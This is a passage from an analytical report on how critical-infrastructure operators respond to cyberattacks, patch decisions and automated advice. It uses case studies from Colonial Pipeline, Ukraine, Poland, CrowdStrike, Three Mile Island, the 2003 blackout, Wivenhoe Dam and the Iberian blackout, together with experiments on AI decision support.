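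The supervisor knew that ransomware was in the office systems, but nobody yet knew where the attack had started, how far it had spread or whether it had reached the pipeline's controls. People alone made the decision to shut down the pipeline. Everyone at Colonial had authority to stop work if they believed safety was at risk, so the supervisor could order the shutdown without waking the chief executive.

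Colonial stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes but only began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May. In between, staff ran some local lines by hand, searched the company's systems for malware and drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the pipeline. *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a hearing record from the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reports that Colonial supplied about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, that drivers bought in a panic and that many filling stations ran out. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the coins. A month after the attack, Colonial was still bringing seven finance systems back online.

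The company could instead have cut the links between the office and OT networks (step 3) and kept pumping. This might have avoided the shortage if the malware had not crossed over and the controls could run alone, but if it had crossed over, operators could have lost control of a pressurised fuel line. Blount credits the response with stopping the malware from spreading, but in his testimony he reports no evidence that it was about to reach the controls, and he had an interest in defending the decision.

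The halt was reasonable, given how little was known at 5:55. The restart was the weaker point, because a company that can't quickly establish whether its control systems are infected turns a precaution of a few hours into an outage of several days. Stop-work authority did not settle when the pumps could start again. A tested way to run without the office network would have given the supervisor a better option.

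### Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers who had already reached the controls of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine struck them within 30 minutes of each other. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the US power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes how the attackers took over operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened breakers through the normal control screens. At least 27 substations went offline and about 225,000 customers lost power.

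The intruders also made recovery harder. They erased computers and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies couldn't have reclosed the breakers remotely even if their screens had worked. In at least one case, the intruders flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The operators could see that someone else was controlling the grid, but they couldn't know what the intruders would do next.

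The companies switched to manual operation. Published accounts don't name the people who gave the order or mention any software that recommended it. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the companies were continuously monitoring their control networks for intruders. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators recovered quickly because switching to manual operation in effect disconnected the infected workstations and servers from the grid.

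Power returned within several hours, but the companies still had to replace damaged equipment and run the grid with reduced control. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert issued two months after the attack, described all three companies as still operating under constraints.

Waiting for the control system to recover would have left customers without power for longer. Restoring remote control first would have been even riskier, because the intruders might have used it to open the breakers again. The attackers came in through remote connections, so cutting remote access after the first strange breaker operation could have saved some substations. A phone call from the first company to the other two might also have saved some, if it had come in time. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut remote access quickly.

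Manual switching worked because the companies still had people who could operate the equipment. A utility that has lost those skills, or never practised them, can't count on the same recovery. CISA's alert advises companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation, which is a worse situation than one that has stopped.

### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants. The sites responded in three different ways, and at one of them software determined the response.

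At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that let grid companies monitor and command the sites. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from Poland's national incident response team, found that the farms lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating. Nobody had to order this, because the equipment could run without the link. Shutting the farms down as a precaution would have reduced the electricity supply during a cold spell, although losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Leaving them running was also risky, because at two sites the attackers had disabled relays of a type that detects and isolates electrical faults.

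At the larger heat plant, which supplied nearly half a million customers, the attackers launched a data-destroying program, called a wiper, across the company's network. Antivirus software missed it, but an endpoint detection and response product had planted decoy files and blocked the wiper when it began altering them. This halted the damage on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running. In the terms of the earlier section on authority, the system acted and then reported.

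If the software had needed human approval, many of those machines would probably have been lost, because the wiper would have kept overwriting files while someone checked. The software did not prevent all the damage, since the attackers also started a server from a different operating system and overwrote parts of its disks. Months earlier, the same product had flagged a likely theft of passwords. Closing off the intruder's access then might have prevented the December attack, but CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same people were responsible for both.

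People handled the attack on the smaller plant, which heated the homes of about 50,000 residents. At about 7 a.m. its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that attackers had stopped the controllers and locked them with a password.

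At about 7:30, the operators began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers stayed connected until about 10:10. The plant recovered after a short outage, and no customer lost heat. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

The contractor explanation was based on accurate local knowledge, but it was wrong. The situation resembled the storm case, but with the opposite answer. If the operators had suspected an attack, they could have cut off the intruders before reloading anything. Instead, the attackers had more than two and a half hours in which they might have stopped the controllers again. But the operators would have needed to know which link to cut. The attackers had failed to get through the plant's firewall and instead came in from a wind farm over a private mobile network,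 through a controller that still had its default password.

The quick reset was still a sensible choice in freezing weather. If the plant had spare controllers, fitting them and setting the originals aside would have kept the logs without much delay. The company reported the stoppage even though it did not think an attack had caused it, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day.

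Accounts differ on how close Poland came to disaster. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying that the main attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's finding about the 30 farms doesn't support that claim for the grid as a whole, though losing the larger heat plant in such weather would still have been serious.

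### Why patching is different in OT

An operator can reverse most disconnections by reconnecting. A patch is harder to take back, especially when it stops a machine from starting.

Many patches need a restart. If a control room has two servers, operators can patch the standby, switch to it and then patch the other. Field controllers often have no standby, and updating one commonly means stopping its program. The attackers in the Polish incident left the turbine's controllers in that same stopped state. If a controller doesn't restart after the update, somebody has to travel to the site.

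Vendor testing takes time because a small change can disrupt software that expects a particular version of the operating system. A patch may work on an office computer and still slow a control program enough to make it miss readings. An owner who installs it without the vendor's approval may also lose the vendor's support, which may be needed during an emergency.

Plants save patches for a maintenance window, a planned period when stopping the equipment does little harm. For a power station, that may be the spring or autumn, when demand is low. For the more important grid systems, NERC's standard CIP-007 gives a company 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way.

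A utility can temporarily protect an unpatched system by switching off the vulnerable feature, blocking the network port it uses or allowing connections only from one named computer. Leo Simonovich, a Siemens Energy executive writing in POWER, recommends similar measures for the growing amount of equipment that no longer receives patches. These protections can fail if the utility has misunderstood how attackers reach the flaw, so it should test them and set an end date.

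Changing a password can matter more than installing a patch. Colonial's attackers used an old remote-access account that required only a password. SANS and E-ISAC found that the attackers in the Ukrainian case used stolen passwords, and that nobody had seen them exploit a software flaw. In Poland the attackers logged in to many devices with default passwords. Some of the Polish firewalls had gone unpatched for long periods, so the attackers may have first got in through a software flaw. But up-to-date software would not have protected a controller that still used the default password listed in its manual.

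### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. Windows machines that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and some emergency call centres lost the use of computers.

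The crashes came from a software fault, not an attack. CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced them to a mismatch between the update and the program that read it. The update called for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of its data. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

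Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but that setting didn't cover this kind of update. They had in effect accepted an automated action that they would have no time to veto, and many had not realised it. Recovery was slow because staff often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, which could take days at a flooded pump station.

Falcon is the same type of product as the software that blocked the wiper in Poland. Both the rescue and the outage depended on software with deep access to the computer and permission to act without human approval. Removing such products from every control-room computer would therefore give up real protection. A utility can instead send each update to a test machine first, wait some hours, and never update both members of a redundant pair at once. The delay leaves the remaining machines slightly behind on new threats,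 but this is usually worth it for a computer that runs pumps. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over these updates.

### An urgent patch during a storm or shortage

AI has made urgent patch notices far more common. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November 2026 article in Clubic, put the year's total at more than 100,000 by mid-month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

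Any single notice is therefore unlikely to concern a flaw that attackers exploit. But the share has held steady at 1.4% while the number of flaws has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, to about 1,400 so far this year. Attackers may also need less time to exploit a known flaw. Simonovich writes that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes. He gives no source for the figure and his company sells industrial security, but a utility can no longer assume that it has weeks before someone tries to exploit a flaw.

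As an invented example, suppose a patch arrives during a storm and no attacker is known to be using the flaw it fixes. The utility takes the 1.4% as the chance that someone will use it, and guesses that one in 20 such attacks would reach its own server before the storm ends. The chance of an attack on its server through this flaw is then 0.07%. If one rushed patch in 50 stops the server, patching during the storm is nearly 30 times as likely to cause an outage as to prevent an attack, so it makes sense only if the attack would do at least that many times as much harm as the outage.

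Suppose attackers are already using the flaw, so the 1.4% no longer applies and the chance of an attack on the server rises to 5%, more than the 2% chance of a failed patch. If blocking one port would stop nine attacks in ten, the remaining risk falls to 0.5%, and the utility should block the port tonight and patch after the storm. If nothing else can protect the server and attackers can reach it, patching or disconnecting it may be worth the danger.

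A supply shortage, like a storm, makes patching riskier, because restarting a power station's controls could cut output that the grid has too little spare generation to replace. The 1.4% is also an average over all kinds of software, so a flaw in an internet-facing firewall deserves more concern than one in a program that only two engineers can reach. A patch adviser needs to rank flaws not only by severity but also by whether anyone is exploiting them, whether attackers can reach the device, and what a restart would interrupt at the time.

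### First steps for each recommendation

The table applies the same approach to all five kinds of security recommendation. An operator should skip the first step when people are in immediate danger.

| Recommendation | First question to ask | Reversible first step | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | What stops working without this link, and how soon? | End remote workers' access, with a set time for review | The trigger for the next step has occurred, and the site can run without the link |
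| Block | Who is using this account or command tonight? | Suspend the one account at the one station | The account holder denies the session, or the activity moves to another account |
| Shut down | Can the process run safely under local control while somebody checks? | Switch to local control and reduce output | An independent reading is unsafe, or operators can't trust the controls or protections |
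| Patch | Is anyone exploiting this flaw, and can they reach the device? | Switch off the vulnerable feature or block its port | The vendor has approved the patch and a standby can take over, or attackers are using the flaw and no temporary protection works |
| Restore | Is the intruder still connected, and is the backup current? | Disconnect the device from the network and copy its logs | The intruder's route is closed and an engineer has checked the backup's settings, or the service can't wait |

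## Four emergencies in power and water systems

Three Mile Island in 1979, the North American blackout of 2003, the Wivenhoe Dam flood of 2011 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 were physical emergencies, not cyberattacks, and none involved advice from security software. They still help in judging such advice because official inquiries recorded much of what the automation showed and what the operators believed. The public record of attacks such as Oldsmar and Colonial Pipeline contains less of this information.

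### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

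A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced water into the cooling system, the right response to a leak.

The operators judged how much water the system held from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally contains both water and steam. The steam lets operators control the pressure, so they were trained not to let the tank fill completely. Normally, a high level meant plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water, and no instrument measured the water in the reactor.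 The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, another sign of a leak, but a valve there had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the operators were used to high temperature readings.

Within about five minutes the operators had switched off one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the system lost some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected a leak and had a backup valve closed, but by then the fuel was badly damaged. About half of the reactor core melted, although the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

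The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. It also blamed their training and the plant's procedures. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until somebody closed the backup valve. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, mainly blames the training, which explains why the operators overrode the pumps but does not make their decision correct.

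The operators could have found the contradiction by asking what had triggered the pumps. The trigger was low pressure, and a system too full of water would normally have had high pressure. But more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and a shift supervisor later testified that at least 52 alarms had always been lit in that control room. The operators' knowledge was also a general rule about pressurizers that held only when the system had no leak at the top, whereas a broken-leg exception rests on a recent fact about the particular case.

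### The North American blackout, August 2003

At about 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. Operators could still call up readings for individual lines, but no new alarms appeared. The control room received no warning of the failure, so the screens looked much as they would on a normal afternoon.

The operators also received information by telephone. At 2:32 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, called to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and knew of no fault. At 3:19 American Electric Power called again, with confirmation from equipment at its own substation, and the operator again relied on the lack of alarms. Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*, cites at least three conversations between FirstEnergy and the regional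 coordinator as the trouble grew.

Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators did not know the lines had disconnected. They "took no action", according to the investigators' interim findings, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The company's computer staff knew that a server had failed, and they restarted it, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm software, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

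Shortly before 4:06 p.m. another major line disconnected, and the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop it. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected would have prevented the blackout.

The alarm software was only one cause. BTW Media, a technology news site, points out that the grid was still within its operating limits until shortly before 3:05, and that poor planning, maintenance and coordination all contributed. The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its own analysis tool was not working for most of the afternoon because an engineer had switched off its automatic runs and forgotten to switch them back on. NERC also found that no specific procedure required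 FirstEnergy to tell the coordinator if FirstEnergy's alarms failed.

This was an automation error of omission, in which operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that all was well. Dismissing one phone call was understandable, but dismissing several was not. Suppose, for illustration, that on one afternoon in 1,000 a dead alarm system is hiding real faults, and that every neighbour calls when this happens. On any other afternoon, each neighbour has a one-in-50 chance of calling by mistake. After one call, a mistaken caller is still about 20 times as likely as a dead alarm system. After calls from two separate neighbours, a dead alarm system is about 2.5 times as likely as two mistaken callers, and after calls from three it is about 125 times as likely as three mistaken callers. A second call from the same neighbour counts for less, unless it brings new evidence, as the 3:19 call did.

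### Wivenhoe Dam, 2011

At Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, engineers decided on releases by applying a written flood manual to computer models' estimates of how much water would reach the dam. The case is therefore more about following written rules under uncertainty than about disagreeing with a machine.

The dam stores drinking water up to 67 metres above sea level and keeps the space above that for floods. While the lake was fairly low, the manual let engineers limit releases to keep rural bridges open. As it rose, keeping homes dry took priority over the bridges. Once the lake seemed likely to pass 74 metres, protecting the dam came first, because a collapse would have sent the whole lake towards the city.

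In January 2011 the engineers knew how much rain had fallen and how fast the rivers were rising. The forecasts of how much more rain would fall, and whether it would land above or below the dam, were less certain. The engineers chose releases mainly by using models of the rain that had already fallen. A large early release could flood people downstream unnecessarily if the storm then missed the catchment, but holding water back used up space that the dam would need if the forecast proved right.

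The threshold formula for isolating a network can express both arguments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a larger early release would prevent 19 units of flood damage if the heavy rain came. If the release only closed rural bridges, a loss of 1 unit, it would be worthwhile when the chance of heavy rain was above one in 20. If it flooded homes, a loss of 10 units, the chance would have to be above about one in three. An uncertain forecast can therefore be enough to justify a release that closes bridges but not one that floods homes.

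The engineers increased releases gradually until 11 January, when more intense rain raised the lake above 74 metres. They then increased the release from under 3,000 cubic metres a second early that morning to about 7,500 by evening. Homes and businesses flooded on 11 and 12 January. *Water authority levels a dam good defence*, by the Australian law firm Barry Nilsson, attributes the flooding to the release combined with heavy rain in the river's catchment and tributaries, some of which join the river below the dam.

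A state commission of inquiry reported in March 2012 that the engineers had departed from the manual on 8 and 9 January by continuing a strategy for protecting bridges when they should have switched to one for protecting homes. It also doubted their later account of which strategy they had used and when. However, a hydrologist advising the inquiry thought the engineers had come close to the best result the manual allowed. Both findings could be true, because the engineers could have released nearly the ideal amount of water while following the wrong strategy.

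Thousands of flood victims brought a class action in New South Wales, led by a sports shop whose premises had flooded. The judgment, *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Auth* (2019), dealt at length with whether the manual required forecasts and whether the engineers had to use actual or predicted lake levels. According to the court's summary, published by the victims' law firm Maurice Blackburn (2019), the judge held that the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts, both to choose a strategy and to guide releases. The judge found that they had not done so, had breached the manual in other ways and had been negligent. The judge also held that the manual did not have the force of law but determined what care the engineers owed.

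The dam's owner, Seqwater, and the contractor SunWater both appealed. SunWater and the third defendant, the state of Queensland, then settled with the victims, leaving Seqwater as the only appellant. GreenCareer's *Court rejects dam appeal* gives the settlement amount as 440 million Australian dollars. In September 2021, three judges of the New South Wales Court of Appeal allowed Seqwater's appeal and set aside the orders against it (*Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons*, 2021).

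Seqwater had dropped its challenge to the findings about its duty of care shortly before the hearing, according to Maurice Blackburn. It still argued, among other things, that Queensland law held a public authority to a lower standard of care, as Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* explains. The victims later tried to restore the 2019 result but failed.

The appeal settled Seqwater's liability but did not establish that basing releases on rain that had already fallen had kept the flood as small as possible. Over ten years, an inquiry and two courts reached different conclusions about much the same decisions. An engineer with a few hours to choose a release could hardly have predicted how each would interpret the manual. A rule that depends on predictions should therefore specify which forecast to use and how likely the rain must be before operators change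 strategy.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected about 55 million people, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025) calls it the first documented case in Europe of a cascading failure driven by overvoltage.

Voltage on a transmission grid depends on *reactive power*, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work but maintains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Equipment raises the voltage when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Lines tend to absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so reducing the flow through a line can raise the voltage.

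Power across the grid swung back and forth at 12:03 p.m. and again at 12:19. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had a joint protocol with its French counterpart for such oscillations. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US power research institute EPRI, describes recordings of Red Eléctrica staff discussing a shortage of power stations in the south that could control voltage. They mentioned the market's merit order, which brings the cheapest plants on first, as an obstacle to starting more. The recordings don't show whether they thought they had authority to depart from it. Iberdrola and Endesa, energy companies with an interest in the outcome, paid for the review, and Endesa supplied the recordings.

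The staff cut exports to France, changed how a cable between the two countries operated and reconnected transmission lines. Bialek counts 10 reconnected lines, while *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports 11. Over the whole morning, staff made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the investigation's conclusions in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Readers can use them to distinguish what people did from what equipment did automatically.

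| Event | Who or what acted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting exports and reconnecting lines | Operators, under the shared protocol | Reduced the oscillations and raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range |
| Switching shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power | Operators, by hand | About 58% of capacity was connected at 12:32, with no time to connect the rest |
| Holding reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Controls at wind and solar plants | Plants absorbed less when their output fell, so the voltage rose |
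| Disconnecting plants because of high voltage | Automatic protection | Removed more absorption and raised the voltage again |
| Cutting off customers as the frequency fell | Automatic load shedding | Failed to stop the collapse |

The collapse was fast. A transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, and two further groups of plants disconnected within about 20 seconds. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had failed. Some plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the protection to trip at a lower voltage than the rules required the plants to withstand. Load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Bialek explains that cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines, which tended to raise the voltage further.

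Investigators disagree about how well the manual actions worked. ENTSO-E calls them successful in damping the oscillations. EPRI calculated that damping was close to zero in the periods it examined and concluded that the actions had treated symptoms. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that predefined steps against one problem made another worse, which is the most useful lesson for someone writing a procedure.

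The case offers little evidence about conflict between operators and software, because the accounts above describe no automated recommendation that an operator rejected. Control rooms commonly have tools that warn of coming voltage problems, but EPRI found no published record of which tools Red Eléctrica had or what they showed that day. Such tools typically run every five to 15 minutes, so their results may be out of date after several quick switching actions.

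The case is stronger evidence that manual control can be too slow. No one could have approved or vetoed each step in the last half-minute, and connecting the remaining reactors by hand took too long. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically and changing the defence plans to deal with fast rises in voltage. More automation would probably have helped in that half-minute, but only with settings that suited high voltage.

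### Evidence, time and reversibility

| Case | Evidence of what operators saw and believed | Time available | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Strong: instrument records and sworn testimony | More than an hour and a half before the core began to lose its water cover | They could turn the emergency pumps back up, but could not repair melted fuel |
| 2003 blackout | Strong: telephone recordings and computer logs | One hour from the first line lost to a tree until the cascade | They could reconnect customers after a deliberate cut, but could not stop the cascade |
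| Wivenhoe Dam | Detailed, but courts and experts disputed its meaning | Several days | They could release stored water later, but could not recover released water |
| Iberian blackout | Partial: good grid measurements, little on what the control room's tools showed | About half an hour from the first oscillation, then under 90 seconds | They could switch lines again within minutes, but could not stop the cascade |

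The Iberian measurements also have gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault recordings, so it could not determine why their plants had disconnected. Poorly synchronised clocks also left the exact order of some events uncertain. The panel was reasonably but not fully independent. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), but its 49 members included one from Red Eléctrica. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* records that the company denied any wrongdoing.

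In Pennsylvania and Ohio, the operators had time to check and could have reversed course, yet they kept to their first explanation for an hour or more. A longer veto window would not have helped them, because they needed something to make them doubt that explanation, such as the colleague who arrived at Three Mile Island with the next shift and had not been there when the others formed it.

Waiting also had different effects in the four cases. At Wivenhoe, holding water back let operators put off releasing it for a while, but it filled the storage space they needed to keep waiting. In Ohio, lines kept failing while no one acted, which left fewer to carry the load. Engineers should check what waiting uses up before they class it as the reversible option.

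Three Mile Island is the only one of the four emergencies in which operators clearly overrode a correct automatic action. In Ohio, operators trusted automation that had failed. The Iberian operators followed a protocol that had a harmful side effect, and at Wivenhoe the dispute was over what the rule required. These cases are too different to show whether people or machines should generally make the final decision, and the Überlingen collision could not show this either.

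### Why inquiries miss good decisions

None of these four cases contains a clear example of an operator rightly overriding an automatic action. The arriving supervisor at Three Mile Island came closest, by acting on signs of a leak that contradicted the indicator light. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in Japan provides a well-documented override of a person's instruction. On 12 March 2011 the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, was using seawater to cool a damaged reactor when a company representative at the prime minister's office told him to stop. Yoshida quietly told staff to continue, then announced over a video link that the pumping would stop.

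Yoshida knew that the reactor had no other source of cooling, and the objection from Tokyo included no reason to think that stopping would be safer, so his decision to continue was sound. The company later found that some of the water had leaked away through other pipes before reaching the reactor. The decision became public because the accident was a disaster for other reasons, and few people outside the company might have heard of it if the cooling had worked everywhere.

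Governments set up inquiries after serious harm. Overriding bad advice or following good advice usually prevents that harm, so neither gives anyone much reason to investigate. An invented example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose operators have doubts about 1,000 automated recommendations, and one wrong decision in 20 leads to a disaster and an inquiry.

| Decision | Total | Right | Wrong | Inquiries |
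|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 400 | 320 | 80 | 4 |
| Comply | 600 | 540 | 60 | 3 |

Operators made 860 good decisions, but none appear in the seven inquiry reports. One override in five was wrong, compared with one act of compliance in ten. Readers can't calculate these rates from the reports, which don't count the ordinary cases. They might instead conclude that overriding and complying were about equally risky, since the inquiries divide four to three between the two.

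A real example of selection came 18 months before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. BTW Media recounts that the pressurizer level rose and the operators interrupted the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at low power, the operators closed the backup valve in time, and the core was undamaged. The operators made much the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island, but no presidential commission followed, and the warning did not reach the Pennsylvania operators in a form they could use.

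Something similar happened in Spain. EPRI notes that voltage rose very quickly on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout, and fell just as quickly two days later. Nobody has published a full report on either event. In a few lines of a document about the Spanish failure, EPRI also describes a success in Sweden in 2022, when a seven-second fault caused 35 voltage-control devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse.

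Hindsight distorts the record further. Once investigators know that a valve was stuck, the hot pipe stands out from 100 alarms, and once the rain has fallen, it seems obvious which forecast the engineers should have trusted. A fair test of the Wivenhoe engineers would include every forecast of heavy rain the engineers had received that season, including those for storms that missed. Judging FirstEnergy's operators fairly would also require knowing how often neighbouring companies had called about faults that turned out to be trivial. Investigators could still reasonably blame the operators for ignoring repeated calls, but not for failing to foresee a blackout across eight states.

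Hindsight can also make a good decision look bad. If a FirstEnergy operator had understood the danger at 3:45 and cut off 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, the wider blackout would probably not have happened. The public would have seen only that the company had disconnected many of its customers on a warm afternoon, and any inquiry might well have focused on why the operator did it.

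## How people respond to machine advice, and which displays help

Inquiries mostly record decisions that ended badly. Experiments can also count good decisions, because researchers set up the emergency and know the right answer. They can also give the same problem to people with different displays. However, participants know that nobody will get hurt, and few are experienced operators. Two of the most relevant recent experiments used a simulated chemical plant and simulated medical emergencies, and neither involved security software.

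### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 volunteers run a simulated plant that turns methanol into formaldehyde. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23. The first group saw every alarm and used paper procedures. The second also used paper procedures, but had a filter that removed less important alarms. The third had the filter and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the filter, on-screen procedures and AI support, which detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed recovery steps suited to the situation.

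The participants faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, so they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so they also had to regulate a pump to keep the pressure up. The hardest was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the temperature down for 18 minutes, until a field operator had supposedly fixed it.

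The analysis covered 87 people. Nearly everyone dealt with the easiest fault, whatever aids they had, but those with AI support reacted and recovered faster than those with only the filter and on-screen procedures. AI support also made people faster on the nitrogen fault, brought their pump settings closer to the correct range and led to safer outcomes, but it did not significantly reduce the rate of outright errors.

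During the alarm flood, only the filter significantly reduced errors. Neither on-screen procedures nor AI support made a significant further difference. Even for the filter, the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.034), because the researchers ran 31 tests comparing the groups with and without it, and one or two would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data, which gave different estimates of the chance of success during the alarm flood.

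| Aids available | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Alarm filter | 52% | 38% |
| Filter and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Filter, on-screen procedures and AI support | 31% | 45% |

Both models rank the people without aids last, but their results differ on whether AI support helped. The regression gives the type of support a single coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from one row of the table to the next, so it would have trouble detecting that the filter helped and the later additions did harm. The network can fit such a reversal, but with only about 21 people in a group, the drop it estimates from 52% to 31% could easily be due to chance.

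The AI support may have helped less during the flood because it gave busy people something else to read. In the network analysis, the number of alarms predicted errors better than anything else the researchers measured, including the type of support. A utility that wants to help its operators in a storm might therefore start by reducing the number of alarms, which it can do without buying an adviser.

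Testing students can show whether a display is readable and whether it helps someone who understands the process but has little experience of running it, as is true of some new staff on a night shift. An operator with 15 years at the site might recognise the nitrogen fault at once and gain little time from the AI's list of steps. The same operator might also know about a sticking valve that makes one of the steps wrong. The experiment did not set out to test wrong advice, so it can't show how well students or experienced operators would resist it.

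### Medical decisions under time pressure

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how 35 practising clinicians from six US hospital systems respond to wrong advice. Each clinician judged 12 simulated cases based on real injured children, deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. A recorded voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinician then had 30 seconds to answer.

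In three cases the clinicians had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as a voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk level and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. Each clinician received 12 recommendations, three of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The two displays did not differ significantly either, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations was better than showing information alone. Neither display made the clinicians measurably slower.

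The clinicians tended to decide early. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing the examination findings, and in 134 of 408 decisions they moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Wrong recommendations appeared in time for 71 decisions and changed a right answer to a wrong one in only two of them. Correct recommendations also had a limited effect. They appeared in time for 203 decisions, and clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 15 of these but kept a wrong answer in 51.

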